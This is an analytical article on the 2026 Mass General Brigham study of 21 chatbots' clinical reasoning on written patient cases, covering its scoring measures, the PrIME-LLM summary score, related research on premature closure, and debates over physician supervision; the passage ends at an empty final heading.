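# The 2026 Mass General Brigham call for physician supervision of medical chatbots

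## What the researchers called for

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to text with text. People now routinely ask these chatbots medical questions. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published in *JAMA Network Open* on 13 April 2026, tested 21 LLMs on 29 written patient cases. The team, led from Mass General Brigham, a nonprofit hospital system in Boston, concluded that the models are not ready to make medical decisions without a physician's supervision.

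The work came from the hospital system's MESH (Medically Engineered Solutions in Healthcare) Incubator, an in-house centre for innovation and entrepreneurship. Marc Succi, its executive director and an associate professor at Harvard Medical School, was the corresponding author. Arya Rao, an MD-PhD student at Harvard, was the first author. Their group had run a similar test on an early version of ChatGPT in 2023. In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, Succi said that talk of AI replacing doctors had increased since then, and that he wanted to see whether the models had become better or worse.

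### The wording of the call

The researchers made their call in several versions, which differ in scope. In the paper, Rao and colleagues warned against relying on current models for "unsupervised patient-facing clinical decision-making". This describes a model responding to a patient's complaint by deciding which conditions to suspect, which test to order or whether to start a drug, for example, and the patient acting on the answer without a clinician reviewing it first.

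In the Mass General Brigham press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Succi instead called off-the-shelf models "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment". He did not define "clinical-grade", but the term would ordinarily cover any system that a hospital or company uses in patient care, including software whose output patients never see, such as a program that reads intake notes and orders blood tests. The paper's phrase excludes that program. It clearly covers someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home, while Succi's phrase may not, since no clinic has deployed anything.

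Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, quoted the authors as concluding more harshly that off-the-shelf models lack "the intelligence required for safe deployment". Taken alone, that sentence would rule out even supervised use, since it doesn't mention supervision. Succi has not publicly interpreted it that way. He told Hall (2026), in *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, that the models are unready for meaningful clinical use "without extensive human involvement or oversight", which leaves open the possibility of supervised use.

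Near the end of the paper, Rao and colleagues described the most responsible role for today's models as "targeted, clinician-supervised use in low-uncertainty tasks". The limit to low-uncertainty tasks is stricter than the requirement for supervision. A physician who asks a chatbot to list possible causes of a vague complaint is supervising it, but the task is highly uncertain and so falls outside that role.

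In interviews, Succi was less strict than the published text about physicians' own use of chatbots. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, he said AI tools should not suggest tests or diagnoses without physician oversight, which implies that they may do so with it. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), he advised physicians who use chatbots for such work to be especially critical of the output. Anyone who cites "the Mass General Brigham position" on this use therefore has to choose between the published text and Succi's interviews.

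An off-the-shelf model is a general-purpose model as the public gets it, with no extra medical training, no access to a patient's records and no added tools. Succi tested these models because patients use them, and because most primary care doctors have access to ChatGPT or Claude but lack the means to run a specialised medical system. The team also switched off web search, so the models it tested were slightly more limited than the ones customers use. The findings apply to what Rao and colleagues call baseline reasoning, which they acknowledge added tools might improve.

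Physician supervision, or a "human in the loop", means that a physician reviews a model's output and can correct it before or while it affects care. BMJ Future Health (2026) traces the idea to engineering and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Rao and colleagues did not specify how much review would be enough or who must do it. The paper uses "clinician", which can include nurses and physician assistants, while Succi mostly talks about physicians.

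### The stages of a medical visit

The argument depends on a claim about one stage of a medical visit. Succi gives the example of a patient who arrives at the emergency department short of breath.

The physician first takes a history, asking when the trouble started, whether it gets worse lying down, what other illnesses the patient has and what drugs they take. The physician then examines the patient, in this case by listening to the heart and lungs and checking the legs for swelling. The physician still knows rather little at this point, and several conditions fit the findings.

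The list of those conditions is the differential diagnosis. For breathlessness, it might include heart failure and asthma, which Succi told TechTarget can look alike at first. The physician then orders tests, perhaps blood tests and a CT scan, to tell the conditions apart. Each result makes some conditions more likely and others less. When one condition accounts for the findings, the physician names it as the final diagnosis. Management comes next and consists of the treatment, the monitoring and the decision about whether the patient goes home.

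Real visits are less orderly. In Tradeoffs' *Should I trust AI to diagnose me?* (2025), a physician described a recent patient with the same complaint. The team suspected heart failure and started diuretics, which remove fluid from the body, while the diagnosis was still uncertain. The physician told the story to explain why misdiagnosis remains common.

Succi emphasizes the differential because it determines which conditions physicians test for. A condition missing from the list may go untested for hours or days, and one wrongly included wastes money and time. Reaching the right diagnosis in the end does not undo this harm. Succi told Hall that a physician who starts from the wrong list may have ordered 20 extra tests by then. Rao and colleagues found the models weakest at this stage, with failures on more than 80% of the differential questions under a strict scoring rule. The models did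 best at naming the final diagnosis from a complete file.

The study used vignettes, written cases that teachers and researchers use to test clinical knowledge and reasoning. Rao and colleagues took them from the professional edition of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and gave them to each model in steps, with examination findings and laboratory results following the opening complaint. Vignettes can imitate the order of a visit quite well, but not the history-taking, because someone has already questioned the patient and written down the answers that matter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, Spanish general practitioner Susana Manso García judged the study robust but pointed out that written cases leave out the interaction between doctor and patient and cannot show how the models would affect patients' health.

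### Three ways of using a model

"Medical use of a chatbot" covers at least three situations, and supervision means something different in each.

When a patient consults a chatbot alone, nobody reviews the answer unless the patient takes it to a doctor, and the patient may use the answer to decide whether to see one. The paper's wording fits this case best. A fluent style also does the most damage here, because a lay reader has little else to judge by. In the Healthcare Innovation interview, Succi worried that models can be "confidently wrong".

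A physician may consult a chatbot much as they might look something up or ask a colleague. The physician is then also the supervisor, because they have examined the patient and can check the model's suggestion against what they saw, if they take the trouble. For physicians, Succi judged uses by how much harm an error could do. He told Medical Economics that he was comfortable with visit notes, summaries, plain-language explanations, billing and ambient documentation, in which software listens to a visit and drafts the record. A mistake there might lose the practice some money, he argued, but "a patient does not suffer". That understates the risk a little, since a note that omits a drug allergy can hurt someone at the next visit, but his ranking of the risks is sensible.

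A clinic may also build a model into its operations so that it runs on every case without anyone deciding to consult it. Most of the higher-risk uses Succi lists are of this kind: answering patients' messages, ordering laboratory tests, and renewing prescriptions, including psychiatric ones. The clinic has to design how such a model is supervised. A physician might approve every message before it goes out or check a sample each week, and either arrangement could be called a human in the loop.

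Rao and colleagues tested none of these directly. They put questions to models, without patients or practising physicians, and they state that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. They based their call on the models' answers to those questions, from which they inferred how far anyone should trust the models in use.

The researchers aimed their call at particular companies. Rao and colleagues wrote that vendors now "actively market these systems for patient-facing clinical use", citing announcements that included two from January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on 7 January, presented a section of ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps, get help with test results and prepare for appointments. Four days later Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and health startups,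 along with a way for paying US subscribers to let Claude read their health records. Kahn's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) reported that the company had timed the launch to a large healthcare investment conference. Neither company advertised a replacement for a doctor. OpenAI described its product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Anthropic said that Claude directs users to health professionals for personal guidance. The paper's complaint about marketing models as "diagnostic agents" therefore overstates what these two announcements promised to patients. The complaint is stronger when applied to the uses the products invite, because a person who connects their records and asks why they are short of breath is asking for a differential diagnosis, despite the disclaimer. Anthropic's offer to clinics also included sorting patients'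 messages by urgency, which is close to the work that Succi counts as high-risk. The team had finished its analyses in December 2025 and tested neither product. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) was announcing the feature's opening to adults across the United States, still saying that it supports medical care and does not replace it.

### Three views of supervision

Succi, Rao and their colleagues argue that physicians must supervise chatbots because the models reason badly when information is scarce. They say a physician keeps several possibilities open and revises them as results come in, while a model settles on one answer too early. They found this weakness in their 2023 study and again in the newest models they tested. Succi told Healthcare Innovation that he believes it is built into the technology, because a system that predicts patterns needs plenty of information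 and very little is available at the start of a visit.

Another group of researchers, several of them also at Harvard, reported nearly the opposite. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians on published cases and on the records of real emergency patients in Boston. The model did as well as or better than two experienced physicians at each point in the emergency visit, and its lead was widest at the first assessment on arrival, when the least was known about the patient. If that holds up, a model has most to offer at the stage where Succi most wants a physician in charge. Brodeur and colleagues asked for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time the tool is first used in their care, and for more study of how clinicians and models work together. They did not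 ask for physicians to step aside, and a supporter of supervision could accept both requests. The two groups disagree about what the model can do and whether caution means keeping it away from diagnosis or testing it there.

A third group doubts that human review is a reliable safeguard. In a June 2026 Lancet article, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued that human review of medical AI often becomes a quick approval. They blamed time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Succi conceded part of this when asked how to stop tired physicians from rubber-stamping a model's output. He said he did not know that anyone could ensure it never happens, and that much would depend on how much liability each physician was willing to bear.

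A JAMA essay of August 2026 went further. According to Medical Economics, it argued that where AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. Rao's team and Brodeur's team disagree about whether AI does consistently outperform physicians, and the essay's argument depends on that. The complaint about hasty approval applies however good the model is. If physicians approve what they have no time to read, supervision protects patients poorly, and a weak model makes the failure more dangerous.

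## How the study was done and what it found

### The cases and the procedure

The MSD Manual publishes its cases as online teaching modules. A student or doctor reads part of a case, ticks every answer that applies and then reads on. Independent experts write the cases, which go through peer review. Rao and colleagues used the 29 cases in the manual's January 2025 update.

Most of the questions fall into four groups that follow the course of a visit: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis and management. A fifth group is miscellaneous. Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) described these groups in more detail in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, which tested an early ChatGPT on cases from the same manual. A differential question comes after the history and physical examination. It lists several conditions, and the reader marks those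 that cannot yet be ruled out. A final-diagnosis question comes after the test results. The miscellaneous questions cover medical knowledge related to the case, though not always to the patient.

The differential task was narrower than the phrase "generating a differential" suggests. The team gave the models each question exactly as the manual prints it, presumably with the list of options, so a model had to sort conditions that an expert had already listed. A physician seeing a breathless patient has to think of the possible conditions before sorting them.

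The 21 models came from five developers: six each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, five from Anthropic, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. The oldest, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were released in 2024, and the newest, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, in late 2025. All five developers have released newer models since.

For most models, the team entered each case in stages through a programming interface, and each request included the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier answers. For three OpenAI models (o1, o1-Pro and o3-Mini), the team typed the stages into the ordinary web page within a single session. By the final-diagnosis stage, each model therefore had the full case and its own answer on the differential.

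As Mass General Brigham acknowledged, a model that failed the differential still received the information for the next stage. The case writer had chosen which test results to include. The final-diagnosis figures therefore show how well a model names a condition after someone else has picked useful tests. They don't show whether it would have reached the diagnosis with tests of its own choosing.

The team used the models' default settings, except that it switched off web search. It also left off the optional reasoning setting, which makes some models work through intermediate steps before answering. It ran every case three times because a model can give different answers to the same question. This produced 16,254 responses, or 258 per model per run, which is about nine for each case.

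Nine medical students marked the answers by matching each model's free text to the options in the manual's answer key. Only one student marked each response, whereas in the 2023 study two people marked every answer independently and then compared their scores. Single marking is weaker because a student sometimes has to decide whether a model that calls a condition possible but unlikely has included or excluded it. The repeated runs are somewhat reassuring, since different students usually marked them and the results barely changed. Grok 4's summary score, for example, stayed between 0.77 and 0.79.

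### Two measures of a right answer

Rao and colleagues reported the results on two measures, and much of the confusion about the study comes from reading one as the other.

Accuracy gives partial credit by measuring the share of decisions within a question that the model got right. For example, a question might list eight conditions, five of which belong in the differential. A model that picks four of those five and leaves out the three that don't belong has made seven of the eight decisions correctly, for an accuracy of 0.875.

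The failure rate is the share of questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. A fully correct answer includes every right option and no wrong ones. There is no partial credit, so the same model's answer to the question above counts as a failure.

The 2026 paper defines accuracy only as the mean "proportion correct", but the measure almost certainly includes partial credit. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across the 21 models. Peter Attia MD, the website of a physician who writes about longevity, gave rounded accuracy figures of about 75% for the differential diagnosis and about 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management. The models also failed more than 80% of the differential questions, so the accuracy figure and the failure rate must count different things.

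The paper's regression analysis showed a similar pattern. It estimated how accuracy on other kinds of question differed from accuracy on diagnostic-testing questions. Accuracy was 0.13 higher on final-diagnosis questions and 0.08 lower on differential questions, a gap of 0.21. Gaps could be small for individual models. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the best performers, scored only 0.05 higher on testing than on the differential.

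The gap between differential and final diagnosis is much wider on the strict measure. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reported failure rates above 80% in every model for differential diagnosis and below 40% for final diagnosis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, the failure rate for differential diagnosis reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios, while the best models failed 9% of final-diagnosis questions.

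| Measure | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with partial credit | about 75% | about 85% to 95% |
| Questions answered fully correctly | under 20% | about 60% to 91% |
| As the press release put it | failed more than 80% of the time | correct more than 90% of the time |

Partial credit can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a final-diagnosis question offers five conditions and the model picks the wrong one, the 2023 scoring method would still give it 0.6, because it correctly left out three others. This is one reason to use a strict measure at the end of a case, where there is usually one right answer. At the start, the right answer is a list, and a strict measure counts a single mistake as complete failure.

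No physician answered the same questions under either rule, so the study can't show how the 80% failure rate compares with a doctor's.

### The contrast in the publicity

Most people who heard of the study heard two figures from Mass General Brigham's press release, which said that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time and that all failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Readers will naturally take both as percentages of the same kind of question and conclude that the models went from under 20% right at the start to over 90% right at the end.

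The differential number is a strict failure rate, which Succi described to Healthcare Innovation as failure in "getting the full list" of conditions. The final-diagnosis number can't be equally strict, at least not for all the models, because the weakest ones got only about 60% of the questions right by the strict measure. In the Euronews article *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, Iraola Iribarren (2026) gave the correct range, from around 60% to over 90% depending on the model.

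The press release appears to have mixed the two measures, using accuracy with partial credit for the end of the case and the all-or-nothing failure rate for the start. Alternatively, it may have taken the best models' result at the end of a case and attributed it to all models, then compared it with a figure for every model at the start. An article in The Register, reposted by a forum user called supersquirrel (2026), gave the "leading models" a success rate of 91%, which is equivalent to a strict failure rate of 9%. Mixing the measures seems likelier, since it would explain how a figure above 90% came to cover every model. Either error would make the gap look larger than a like-for-like comparison would.

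Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* still repeated the mixed version as a finding about all the models, and Medical Economics began its interview with Succi by citing the same two numbers. HealthDay avoided the problem by giving failure rates for both stages.

Even with the comparison corrected, the models were weaker on the initial differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis. On the strict measure, every model did at least 40 percentage points better on the final diagnosis, and with partial credit the gap was still about 20 points. But "three quarters of the decisions right" and "fewer than one question in five fully right" describe the same answers, and would give a patient or a hospital manager very different ideas of what a chatbot can do.

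### What changed since 2023

The choice of measure matters even more when comparing the study with its predecessor. In 2023 Rao and colleagues tested only the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They used all 36 cases then in the manual, left out the questions with images, and ran each case three times. They gave a point for each correct decision, so the accuracies they reported include partial credit. ChatGPT scored 60.3% on the differential diagnosis, 76.9% on the final diagnosis and about 72% overall.

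ChatGPT scored highest, at 83.8%, on the case of a 28-year-old man with testicular cancer. It scored lowest, at 55.9%, on a 31-year-old woman whose recurrent headaches came from a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. The team suspected that common diagnoses were easier for it. ChatGPT also declined to name a diagnosis in several cases where it had enough information, and its mistakes with drugs tended to be in the dose rather than the choice of drug.

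The models improved between 2023 and 2026 when judged on the same kind of measure, which the 60% accuracy of 2023 and the 80% failure rate of 2026 are not. Accuracy on the differential rose from about 60% to about 75%, so the share of wrong decisions fell from roughly 40% to 25%. Accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 77% to about 90%. The gap between the two stages remained, at 16.6 percentage points in 2023 and about 21 in the later regression.

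Succi told Medical Economics that there had not been "a lot of performance improvement" on the differential diagnosis in three years. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of about 15 points, though the differential was still the weakest stage by a clear margin. The two studies are also only roughly comparable. Succi described them as using the same set of questions, but the number of cases fell from 36 to 29, and the later study scored image questions for the models that could read them.

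Both studies used publicly available online cases, so the models may have been trained on them and their answers. In 2023 the team noted that 34 of the 36 cases were online before ChatGPT's training data ended, but argued that this did not matter because the answers represent standard care. By 2026 it listed possible prior exposure as a limitation, which is the better view because a model can reproduce a memorised answer without reasoning through the case. Exposure would tend to raise the scores, and could have helped with the final diagnoses. But the models clearly had not memorised the whole answer key, or they would have done much better on the differential diagnoses.

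### The summary score

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, or PrIME-LLM. Succi told Medical Economics that an average can hide a model's weakness in one important area, so the team wanted a score that would fall when performance was uneven. The arithmetic shows that PrIME-LLM hardly falls in such cases.

To compute the score, the team draws a radar plot with five axes spreading from a centre, one for each group of questions. It marks the model's accuracy on each axis, joins the marks into a shape, and divides the shape's area by the area it would have if the model scored 100% on every axis.

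The formula follows from school geometry. Neighbouring axes stand 72 degrees apart, so the marks on two of them form a triangle with the centre. If the accuracies on those axes are *a* and *b*, the triangle's area is half of *a* times *b* times the sine of 72 degrees. Five such triangles make up the shape. A perfect model has five triangles with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, so the half and the sine cancel when one area is divided by the other. For accuracies *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, going round the plot:

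PrIME-LLM = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5

A hypothetical model with accuracies much like those in the study might score 0.75 on the differential, 0.85 on testing, 0.95 on the final diagnosis, 0.90 on management and 0.92 on the miscellaneous questions. Multiplying each accuracy by the next, and the last by the first, gives 0.6375, 0.8075, 0.855, 0.828 and 0.69. The average of these products is about 0.76.

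A model with the same average but an even profile, 0.874 on every axis, would score 0.7639, because each product is 0.874 squared. The uneven model scores 0.7636. Its 20-point gap between the differential and the final diagnosis, the weakness the study is about, therefore lowers the score by just 0.0003.

This is because PrIME-LLM equals the square of the average accuracy plus a small correction. The correction is the average of five products, each found by multiplying two neighbouring accuracies' differences from the average. The accuracies here lie within 10 or 15 points of their average, so those products are tiny.

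Even a severe weakness in one area has little effect on a model's PrIME-LLM score if its average stays the same. Peter Attia MD gave the example of a model that scores 50% in one area but still averages 85%, and said its PrIME-LLM score would reflect the weakness. If the model scores equally in the other four areas, at about 94%, its PrIME-LLM score is 0.715, compared with 0.7225 for a model that scores 85% in every area. Nearly all of the drop from 0.85 comes from the squaring, which applies to every model.

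The correction also depends on the order of the axes. A model that scored 0.5 in two areas and 1.0 in the other three would get 0.65 overall if the two weak areas were adjacent on the plot, and 0.60 if a strong area separated them. A model that scored 0.80 in every area would have the same average but get 0.64. So a lopsided model can beat a balanced one if its weak areas are adjacent. In the order in which Rao and colleagues list the axes, differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing are adjacent, and those were the two areas where they found the most consistent deficits.

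Squaring also explains why PrIME-LLM scores were more spread out, from 0.64 to 0.78, than average accuracy, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The squares of 0.81 and 0.90 are about 0.66 and 0.81, which are already further apart. Rao and colleagues present the wider spread as a strength of the new score and a sign that raw accuracy hides important differences in reasoning. But the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two measures, which means that they put the models in almost the same order, so PrIME-LLM stretches the scale but adds very little information.

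Readers can also mistake the score for a percentage of right answers, especially since the press release gave the range as 64% to 78%. A PrIME-LLM score of 0.78 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 0.88. Succi has suggested that developers and hospital leaders could use the score to judge new products, but they would learn more from the five accuracies, which anyone calculating the score already has. These problems do little to weaken the researchers' main argument, which depends on the results for each stage.

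### Differences between the models

The six leading models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, Google DeepMind's two Gemini 3.0 models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and xAI's Grok 4. Many of the differences among them were not statistically significant. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same developer. The differences between developers were not significant when Rao and colleagues averaged each one's models, and they warned against using those differences to choose a product.

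The team also compared 11 reasoning models, designed to work through intermediate steps before answering, with 10 models not advertised as doing so. The reasoning models averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM and the others 0.67. The advantage was smaller in plain accuracy, about 0.04 per question in the regression. The two results are closer than they look because the squaring in PrIME-LLM nearly doubles small differences at this level. A gain of 0.04 in accuracy becomes about 0.07 in PrIME-LLM, which matches the team's regression on the summary scores.

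It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from reasoning. The reasoning models were also newer on the whole, and GPT-4.5, which the team counted as a nonreasoning model, still reached the leading group. The statistical test treated the three runs of each model as separate observations, 33 against 30, although three runs of GPT-5 provide little more evidence about reasoning models in general than one does. The difference is probably real, but it is less certain than the study makes it look, because only 21 models were compared.

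The comparison may also understate what reasoning can add. The team grouped models by how their developers had designed them but left optional reasoning settings off, so some models in the reasoning group may have answered without using reasoning. Rao and colleagues called the gains modest and stressed that differential diagnosis remained the weak point in the reasoning models too.

The paper is inconsistent about which model came last. The abstract names Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a later passage gives its score as 0.64. But the results section states that Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest PrIME-LLM scores, "substantially below most models". The press release also lists Gemini as last. Both are old, small models, and the conclusions would be the same whichever came last, but reviewers should have caught the inconsistency. Anyone who quotes the ranking should check it against the paper's supplementary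 table of scores.

The patients' age and sex did not significantly predict accuracy. Failure rates were highest for young adults and the middle-aged, but with 29 cases in total, each age group had only a handful, so one or two hard cases could produce that pattern. Models from every developer did poorly on some of the same cases. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign of broad limits in reasoning. It might also mean the answer key for those cases is debatable, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

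### Questions with images

Some questions came with a chest X-ray, a CT scan or an electrocardiogram, and 18 of the models could read these images. Seven of the 18 scored significantly higher on these questions than on text-only ones, by 0.06 to 0.10. Those seven included GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and both Gemini 3.0 models. The other 11 showed no significant difference.

Mass General Brigham said that most of the models improved when they received laboratory results and imaging as well as text, and HealthDay wrote of "robust multimodal performance". But in the paper's discussion, Rao and colleagues called the gains "limited and inconsistent", which is a much better description of improvement in seven of 18 models.

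Even for those seven, the result does not show that seeing an image helped. The team compared questions that had images with different questions that had none, rather than testing the same question with and without its image. Scans and heart tracings tend to come later in a case, when the model has more information about the patient and, as this study found, does better anyway.

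## The case for physician supervision

The argument that a physician should check a chatbot's answers requires more than low scores on the differential diagnosis. Succi, Rao and their colleagues also argue that the differential determines which tests a patient has and how soon. They say LLMs are weakest at this stage because the models settle on one answer while several are still possible, and sound sure of it. Because a patient can't tell a confident error from sound advice, the researchers conclude that a physician has to appraise the output before anyone acts on it.

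The study measured only some of these claims and of those that Succi has added in interviews.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Models do worst on the differential | The study's measurements |
| The weakness has lasted since 2023 | The team's two studies, though scores rose between them |
| A poor differential leads to wrong tests and delay | Clinical experience |
| Models settle too early on one answer | The researchers' interpretation of the scores |
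| The cause is the architecture of LLMs | Succi's belief |
| Patients can't spot a confident error | Succi's judgement, which other researchers have tested |
| Regulation and liability are unsolved | Institutions, whatever the models score |

### How a poor differential does harm

Succi told Medical Economics that a model might reach the right diagnosis and still delay a stroke patient's care by an hour, because it was working through conditions that should not have been on its list of possible diagnoses. His example of the physician who orders 20 extra tests also involves a list with wrong entries. A model that settles on one answer too early makes the opposite mistake: its list is too short, so a condition may go untested. The study's failure rate counts both mistakes alike, but a reviewing physician would have to remove conditions in the first case and add them in the second.

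Few physicians would dispute that the differential guides a visit, but the study didn't test how much harm a model's flawed differential would do. Succi told TechTarget that the model orders its own laboratory tests and gets information based on them. In fact, every model received the same results whatever it had answered, so a flawed differential didn't affect the information it got. The models also scored about eight points higher on choosing tests than on the differential when answers could earn partial credit, so a flawed differential may not lead to equally flawed tests, at least when someone else supplies the options.

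### Whether models settle too early

Rao and colleagues write that LLMs "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, which is one possible explanation of the scores. The paper's results section doesn't separate failures caused by missing conditions from those caused by wrong ones, and only missing conditions would suggest that the models settled on an answer too early.

The partial-credit scores don't show whether the models closed early, either. In the earlier example of a question with eight conditions, five of which belong on the list, a model that picked just one of the five would get four of the eight decisions right, or 50%. If only two of the eight belonged, picking one of them would score 88%. The models' average of about 75% on differential questions is therefore compatible with early closure, but it fits at least as well with models that listed several conditions and got a couple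 of them wrong.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested directly for early closure. They removed the correct answer from half the questions in two sets of multiple-choice medical questions and told five models they could decline to answer. When the correct answer was missing, the models picked a wrong one about 70% of the time.

The team also used open-ended health queries, including some that physicians had judged too vague to answer without more context. The models gave specific guidance anyway in 73% to 96% of cases when a vague query contained no sign of danger, and in 5% to 36% when it suggested something urgent. They were therefore much better at detecting danger than at detecting missing context.

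This is good evidence that models commit themselves too readily, but Handler and colleagues were measuring a different problem from the one Rao's team described, which was models' failure to produce a good differential diagnosis. In one of Handler and colleagues' examples, Grok 3 responded to a patient with recurrent hand tremors by giving a detailed differential and some interim advice. They treated this as premature closure because they thought the model should have sought more information or sent the patient to a clinician instead of offering a differential at all.

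A closer match is *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and the models had to request each further piece of information. Every model scored lowest on differential reasoning, with an average of 44%, compared with 67% for the diagnosis itself. This supports the Mass General Brigham ranking with different cases, a different scoring method and mostly newer models.

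The models also stopped asking for information too soon. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where some requested one or two items before answering. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its last one was too about two thirds of the time. This was partly because the final round set a higher standard, requiring an exact molecular subtype. When Braitsch and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of 17 models, they found errors such as anchoring (clinging to a first impression) in only 9% of evaluations. Early closure does occur, but it may explain fewer of the failures than Rao's team supposed.

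### Whether the architecture is to blame

Succi told Healthcare Innovation that he had expected the models to be better by now. He compared their trouble with scarce information to hallucination, where a model makes things up. He thinks developers can reduce hallucination but never remove it. His group took a similar view in 2023, when Rao and colleagues argued that ChatGPT "lacks reasoning capacity" because it builds an answer by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They called such limits inherent to the model.

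Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health system in New York, had no part in the study but gave much the same explanation in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). He said chatbots mostly match patterns, and that they can interpolate between data they have but can't extrapolate to data they lack.

The study can't test this explanation because all 21 models were LLMs, so the team had no models of a different design to compare them with. Persistence over three years is weak evidence for a built-in limit, since accuracy on the differential rose from about 60% to 75% in that time. A limit might still exist above 75%, but neither of the team's studies identifies one.

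Experiments on timing count against at least part of the explanation. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 written cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the models received the question at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of answers still came within the first two turns. In the other version, the researchers held the question back until the end.

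On one set of cases, GPT-5-mini was right 77% of the time when it first chose to answer, and 95% of the time when the question came last. It also scored about 95% when it received the whole case at once, so getting the facts piecemeal had barely reduced its accuracy. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) similarly reports that where models had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, they ranked the correct one first in 49% to 78% of cases once they had enough evidence.

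Much of the problem is therefore that the model answers too early, which a developer or clinic can change. Instructions can also help. When Handler and colleagues told their models to abstain if uncertain, the rate of wrong picks fell from about 70% to 48%, which is better but still poor. None of this shows that a model can do well with little information, which Succi doubts, and someone still has to gather the facts the model needs to improve.

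Like chatbots, people can settle on a diagnosis too early. In the randomised experiment *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, medical students who met misleading information early in a case spent less time on the case, and this premature closure helped to explain their wrong diagnoses. A supervising physician may make the same mistake.

### What a patient can tell

Rao's team didn't show any answers to patients or score how confident the models sounded. Two studies of lay readers point to a milder version of the claim that patients can't spot a confident error.

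In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded the accuracy of AI answers to questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Across three experiments, 300 lay people then read a mixture of AI and doctors' answers. They could not tell which were which, guessing right about half the time, and they rated the AI answers graded low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some of them garbled, so they didn't set a high standard. The AI answers came from a model that is now old.

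Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot replies about common complaints. Between 62% and 87% judged each accurate reply to be accurate, and between 11% and 36% thought the same of each inaccurate one. The inaccurate reply about a headache with disturbed vision misled the most people, and the one about heartburn misled the fewest. Participants could often tell good advice from bad, though the researchers had labelled the replies themselves without having a clinician check them.

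Tone mattered less than Succi's phrase "confidently wrong" suggests. Denecke and Gabarron found that participants tended to see the chatbot as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. If that holds in real use, developers won't solve the problem by making chatbots sound more hesitant. One reader in three erred on a possibly serious symptom, which is a strong reason to want some check, even if most readers would have noticed the mistake.

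### Which tasks need supervision

Succi would supervise some uses more closely than others. He accepts using models now for paperwork and plain-language explanations. For higher-risk work such as clinical decision support, test orders or prescription renewals, he wants clinics to examine a model's performance critically and in several ways before using it, without relying on vendors' claims.

He gave Hall another example of a low-risk task, radiology worklist triage, in which software sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans. This is an odd choice, because a program that puts a scan showing a brain haemorrhage at the bottom of the list could delay care as badly as a poor differential diagnosis.

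The study tested none of the tasks on Succi's list of acceptable uses, and ranking tasks by potential harm doesn't show how often models make errors in them. The ranking also differs from the paper's limit of "low-uncertainty tasks". Renewing a long-standing prescription for a stable patient involves little uncertainty, yet Succi counts renewals as high-risk. Explaining an ambiguous scan result in plain language is on his acceptable list, though the result is uncertain. A clinic that followed both rules would check the renewal closely and leave the explanation to a physician.

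Succi defends testing off-the-shelf models on the grounds that patients and most physicians use them. This reasoning is sound for a patient at home or a family doctor with a ChatGPT account, but a hospital that automates its prescription renewals may well buy or build something more specialised. The study is a reason to test the hospital's system, but it provides little evidence of how that system would perform.

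### What better scores would not change

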